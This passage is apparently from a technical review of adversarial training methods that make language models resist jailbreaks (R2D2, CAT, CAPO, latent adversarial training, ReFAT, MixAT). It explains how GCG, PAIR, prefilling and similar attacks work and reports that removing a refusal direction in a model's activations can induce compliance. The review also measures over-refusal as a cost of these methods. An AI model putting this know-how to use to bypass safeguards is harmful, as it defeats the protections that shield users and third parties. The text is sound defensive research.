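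- **Amount of training.** Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps, but Xhonneux and colleagues put the original run at 2,000 iterations, each with 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful ones. They took the batch sizes from HarmBench's published code. Lan and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 16 conversations per GPU in each step.
- **Random seed.** Lan and colleagues used only one, so some of the gap could be chance.

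The away loss is unlikely to be the cause. If the target string has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of about 0.35. HarmBench's formula then gives a loss of 0.43, while the token-level version gives 2.30. The token-level version penalizes a compliant answer more heavily, so on its own it should make the model more robust.

The adapters seem a better candidate, since they leave training less capacity to learn both refusal and conversation, but this is a guess, and nobody has established the cause. Lan and colleagues don't plan to release their trained adapters publicly, so other researchers can't run the same attack on both models. Someone would have to repeat the training with and without adapters, preferably with several seeds, which is expensive at 187 H100-hours per run. For now, the 5.5% is best treated as a result about one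 set of released weights, and it may not hold for the R2D2 training method in general.

### What changed inside the model

Lan and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that controls refusal. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Earlier research had found that refusal often depends on a single direction in the space of these vectors. Adding that direction to the vectors makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply.

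To find candidate directions, they compared the model's internal numbers on harmful and safe prompts:

$$r_{p,\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{harmful}}\left[h_{p,\ell}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{safe}}\left[h_{p,\ell}(x)\right],$$

where $h_{p,\ell}(x)$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$ for prompt $x$. They discarded any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on safe prompts. Among the rest, they picked the one that best moved the model's internal state between refusing and complying.

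Through step 100 of the R2D2 run, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24 of Mistral's 32. By step 250 it was in layer 0, the first layer, and its score had dropped from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.13, so the new direction gave weaker control. The late layers still separated harmful prompts from safe ones, but directions there had become harder to remove without disturbing ordinary answers.

The move to layer 0 probably isn't what makes a model robust, because the best direction in the SFT run was already in an early layer at step 50, yet replayed GCG attacks succeeded against that model about half the time. The amount of change doesn't explain robustness either, since the main directions had rotated by up to 53° under SFT and 43° under R2D2 by step 500.

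Lan and colleagues found no sign that R2D2 builds several separate refusal mechanisms, which would leave an attacker who got past one still facing another. At every checkpoint they analysed, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the candidates.

R2D2's single fixed refusal string may be part of the reason. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked repetitive refusal openings to refusal that depends on few directions. More varied openings made refusal harder to remove. But the structure of refusal was just as simple in Lan and colleagues' SFT run, which had no fixed refusal string, so R2D2's string can't be the full explanation.

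They then removed the selected direction while the model was generating answers. In a second test they removed the three main directions at the same layer. On the late R2D2 checkpoints this made the model refuse more, the opposite of what earlier work would suggest. The figures for step 500 are:

| R2D2 model at step 500 | ASR, replayed GCG | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Fully helpful answers | At least partly helpful answers |
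|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.0% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 86.7% |
| One direction removed | 0.3% | 36.4% | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| Three directions removed | 0.0% | 96.8% | 3.3% | 38.3% |

Perhaps the late model uses these early-layer signals to identify ordinary requests, and refuses by default when they are missing. Removing three directions brought back most of the over-refusal seen early in training. The same edit on the SFT model at step 500 only reduced the ASR from 57.8% to 48.8%.

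Lan and colleagues emphasise that stronger refusal reduces helpfulness, and the table supports that. Still, removing just one direction looks like a fairly good tradeoff. The edited model did better than the unedited step-250 checkpoint on all four measures, so the edit did more than undo some of the later training. However, they tested the edited model only with replayed attacks, which had badly understated how vulnerable the step-250 model was.

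Lan and colleagues present the edits as a way to study the model, not as a defence. Their study covers one 7-billion-parameter model, regenerates only two kinds of attack, and includes no multi-turn attacks or human-written jailbreaks. They describe the 60-request test as a sanity check and don't claim that other models would follow the same path.

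## Later training methods for robust refusal

GCG accounts for nearly all of the compute R2D2 uses. Within months of HarmBench's publication, researchers were looking for attacks that needed less compute but could still adapt to the model as it changed during training. Most of these researchers no longer required the attack to be text.

### Perturbing the input vectors

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. An attacker who can edit the embeddings directly can follow the gradient, as in attacks on images. Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on this idea. Their attack adds a small vector to every embedding in a harmful prompt $x$ and improves it over ten steps:

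$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^{k} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta^{k})\big).$$

Here $t$ is the target string, $\alpha$ is the step size, and a limit $\epsilon$ keeps each added vector small compared with a typical embedding. The resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any text a user could type.

The first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps R2D2's combination of losses:

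$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big].$$

The last term is the SFT loss on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, which make up seven eighths of the training examples. The away term is cut off at a log-probability of $-5$, so lowering the target string's probability below about 0.7% barely reduces the loss.

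The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$, and measures how far the preference for refusing has moved:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)}.$$

Training minimises $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is $h = 2$, at which the trained model's odds of refusing rather than complying under attack are about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss penalises overshooting this target as much as falling short of it, so training does not push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

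Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 HarmBench behaviours:

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after CAT | PAIR, before | PAIR, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 25.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75.0% | 5.0% | 87.5% | 10.0% |
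| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Robustness to edited embeddings therefore carried over well to GCG, which CAT never used in training, but less reliably to PAIR. CAPO did better on Phi-3-Mini, where GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every behaviour and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests.

They also ran a control that HarmBench lacked, training Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no attack. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for one model and rose by 2.5 for the other. Training with a single attack step per example lowered it by 62.5 points on Gemma. So the protection came from the attacks rather than from extra training on refusals.

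CAT's Zephyr model refused fewer harmless requests than R2D2 but still refused many. It answered nearly all of 40 harmless commands, while R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. With the chat template, it refused 217 MMLU questions, compared with R2D2's 308. *MixAT* later reported that the CAT model answered only 50.8% of XSTest's safe prompts.

CAT and CAPO used far less computation than R2D2, though the size of the saving depends on how computation is measured. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward passes through the model, which produce predictions, and backward passes, which produce gradients. Five GCG steps on one prompt take 2,570 passes, while ten steps on the embeddings take 20. By their count, a full R2D2 run takes 165.6 million passes, 299 times as many as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT.

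Those totals assume 2,000 iterations with 32 attacked prompts each, the batch size in HarmBench's code. With the 8 prompts per iteration given in the HarmBench paper, R2D2's attacks would take about 41.1 million passes, or 176 times CAT's total. The smaller count may be more accurate, because Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on one A100. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours, while Mazeika and colleagues reported 128 A100-hours.

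### Perturbing hidden activations

An attacker can also edit the model's vectors after they have passed through some of its layers. These hidden activations represent the prompt more abstractly than embeddings do, so changing them might imitate a wider range of attacks. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns text into activations, and a late part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into predictions. The attack and the training then form a pair of nested problems:

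$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker looks for the change to the activations that makes the harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ most likely. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer $y_i$ despite that change. In practice, the attacker changes the activations at four layers at once, and only at the prompt's token positions.

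In the targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) that Sheshadri and colleagues used on chat models, the attack makes a particular harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. R2D2's GCG attack only raises the likelihood of the harmful answer. The older, untargeted form of LAT only makes the harmless answer less likely. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, it gave much weaker protection than targeted LAT against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

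They compared the method with R2D2 by training Llama 2 7B Chat in four ways. Plain refusal training used toward and away losses with no attack. R2D2 added GCG, and the other two versions added attacks on the embeddings, either alone or together with attacks on the hidden layers. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding attacks | Embedding and latent attacks |
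|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| ASR, prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| ASR, AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| ASR, GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| ASR, many-shot prompts with GCG | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 6.33 | 6.32 | 5.69 | 6.22 | 5.86 |
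| Passes relative to refusal training | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

This comparison is some of the best evidence that the attacks in R2D2's training matter. GCG almost never succeeded when training included GCG attacks, but it still succeeded about a fifth of the time when training used the same kind of losses without attacks.

Latent attacks did at least as well as R2D2 on every measure except AutoPrompt, where the difference is tiny. But most of the benefit seems to come from attacking the embeddings. Attacking the hidden layers as well changed the PAIR result from 3.0% to 2.5%, well within the variation between runs, and may have reduced conversational ability.

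R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as the latent method but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The ratios differ because GCG spends most of its passes scoring candidate prompts, and a GPU can score many of these at once without computing gradients. GPU-hours are the more useful figure for someone deciding whether they have enough compute to use the method.

R2D2 also looks much better in this table than it did in HarmBench, where PAIR succeeded 48.0% of the time. Part of the difference is that Sheshadri and colleagues graded the answers with StrongReject, a stricter automatic judge than HarmBench's classifier. When they regraded the answers with HarmBench's classifier, PAIR's success rate on R2D2 rose to about 18%, compared with 39% on the original Llama 2.

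The starting model is a likely reason for the large gap that remains. HarmBench's R2D2 began with a base model that had never learned to refuse. Llama 2 Chat already refused most harmful requests, including many disguised ones, so R2D2 only had to strengthen that behavior. The starting model may also explain why this version answered 93.8% of harmless requests, even though GPT-4 had written them to resemble the harmful ones. The training data also differed, so this comparison can't show how much the starting model mattered.

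Sheshadri and colleagues used the same away loss as R2D2, $-\log(1-p)$, and their models stayed useful, although Xhonneux and colleagues had found no workable model with that loss. The loss can evidently work with continuous attacks, at least on a model that starts out fairly safe.

On Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced the SFT loss in the latent method with a penalty for changing the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations. They suspected that this preserves ability better when the model is already stronger than its training data. The latent method reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. Plain refusal training reduced the success rate to 3.9% with no loss on MMLU.

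### Removing the refusal feature

The methods so far all search for an attack. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) argues that this search is largely unnecessary because successful jailbreaks tend to have the same effect inside the model. Its method, ReFAT, starts from the refusal feature, a harmful-versus-safe direction like the one Lan and colleagues traced through R2D2's training.

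Yu and colleagues offered three pieces of evidence that removing this feature can stand in for an attack:

- They took prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates that had worked, and measured how each attack had moved the model's activations. All four had moved them away from the refusal feature, far more than chance would predict. Inside the model, the harmful request had come to look harmless.
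- They ran the same successful prompts again while holding the refusal feature at its usual value for harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working, which suggests that the change in the feature helps cause the jailbreak.
- They compared the feature with 99 random directions. Directions taken from the last few layers weakened the preference for refusing more than almost any random one did.

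The second of the three tests is the most convincing. The third is weaker than it sounds, because a model's activations have thousands of dimensions and 99 random directions cover very little of that space. A gradient search might well find a more damaging direction than the refusal feature.

Training is then simple. Every four steps, the trainer recomputes the feature from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so it keeps up with the changing model. For some of the harmful prompts, chosen at random, the trainer removes the feature from the activations $h$ at each layer,

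$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h,$$

where $\hat r$ is the feature scaled to length one. The model then has to learn to refuse without its clearest internal sign that the request is harmful. The rest of the training is ordinary SFT on refusals and helpful conversations, with no away loss.

Yu and colleagues retrained R2D2 and CAT for comparison. They tested every model on 200 standard HarmBench behaviours and 200 requests from AdvBench, an older dataset, and averaged the verdicts of three graders. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the results were:

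| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal feature removed | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |

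Among ordinary jailbreaks, ReFAT improves on R2D2 most clearly against PAIR and human-written templates, the kinds of attack that R2D2 handled badly in HarmBench. ReFAT also does better when the refusal feature is removed, but this is weaker evidence because ReFAT was trained on that attack. On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT again had lower attack success rates than R2D2 under GCG (13.3% vs. 22.5%) and PAIR (11.5% vs. 19.4%), but the released LAT model had a lower rate than either under GCG, at 9.1%.

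ReFAT needs on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per example, while R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes and 6 backward passes. Yu and colleagues describe this as about 1,700 times less computation. That figure matches the ratio of forward passes alone, and counting both kinds of pass gives about 1,030.

GCG succeeded 22.7% of the time against the version of R2D2 in the table, but it failed on every standard behaviour against the released weights. Lan and colleagues' retrained model was also far weaker than the released one. Both groups describe training adapters instead of the full weights, which makes adapters a somewhat more likely cause of the weakness, though the starting models and data also differed.

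The two groups got conflicting results when they removed the refusal feature from an R2D2 model. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.6% to 44.6% in Yu and colleagues' test, while the model refused more in Lan and colleagues' test. Yu and colleagues removed a separate direction at every layer and had started from a chat model that could already refuse harmful requests. Either difference could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested which does.

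GCG still succeeded against ReFAT in some cases, often with prompts that pushed the model into another language or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, so it probably captured harmfulness less well in other languages and in slang. They suggest computing it from more varied text.

### Mixing rewritten prompts with continuous attacks

*MixAT* is the most direct test of Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training may need several kinds of attack. It takes a harmful request, has another language model rewrite it with one of the 40 persuasion techniques in PAP, and then runs CAT's continuous attack on the rewritten version:

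$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritings. The continuous attack starts from the plain request in about half the batches, because models trained only on rewritten requests became worse at refusing plain ones.

The paper compares this with training on either attack alone, and with DualAT, which alternates between the two without ever combining them on one prompt. All of these models belong to the Zephyr family, and the attack columns cover 40 behaviours:

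| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human templates | At least one attack works | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (continuous only) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| PAP only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
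| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The results largely support HarmBench's call for diverse attacks in training. Each model trained on one type of attack was highly vulnerable to some other attack, which worked on at least 70% of the behaviours. Training on two types lowered the success rate of the most effective attack to 22.5% or less. Combining both types on the same prompt also worked better than alternating between them at most mixing ratios, so how the attacks are mixed seems to matter too.

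The sample is small, but a larger test without GCG gave similar results. At least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of 240 behaviours against MixAT and 56.2% against CAT. Scores in the middle of the range are less reliable. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%.

R2D2's 7.5% attack success rate under PAIR also looks like an exception. On 40 harmful prompts from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 87.5% of the time. R2D2 refused all of these prompts in their plain form, so it had learned to refuse such requests, but this mostly didn't generalize to PAIR's rewordings. MixAT resisted PAIR on both sets.

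All these successors kept R2D2's practice of adapting the attacks to the model as it trains, and another experiment supports that choice. When the researchers instead generated every training attack in advance against the original model, the share of behaviours on which at least one attack worked doubled from 12.5% to 25.0% on Zephyr and rose from 25.0% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

MixAT is also cheap. By the paper's estimate, training Zephyr with it costs about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG to 10% of the examples, with 100 steps each, lengthened the run from about 2 hours to 16 on the same GPU. The extra protection against GCG may be worth the added time for a single small model, but the researchers thought it too expensive to use by default.

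Over-refusal remains the main drawback. The model trained with MixAT answered 74.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, much better than R2D2, but this figure ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% when the researchers changed only the random seed. Larger or more capable models answered fewer after training, at 40.0% for Llama 3 8B and 47.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, though both had answered at least 98% before it.

### Adaptive attacks and work in 2026

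Most of these results come from standard attacks, which are easier to defend against than attacks tailored to a particular defence. Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT's Zephyr model with the adaptive attack that had broken R2D2 every time, and the attack failed on all 39 behaviours they report. But they used its published settings and didn't redesign it for CAT, so this test was closer to a standard attack than to an adaptive one.

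A redesigned attack would probably do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The defences they broke included some trained on known attacks. They did not test R2D2.

Work on training against internal perturbations continued in 2026. Activation consistency training was proposed in May, and a low-rank form of latent adversarial training in July. The July work concerns classifiers rather than chat models. It uses the name R2D2 for a procedure that follows Howe and colleagues (2024) instead of HarmBench's algorithm, so its R2D2 figures aren't comparable with the ones above.
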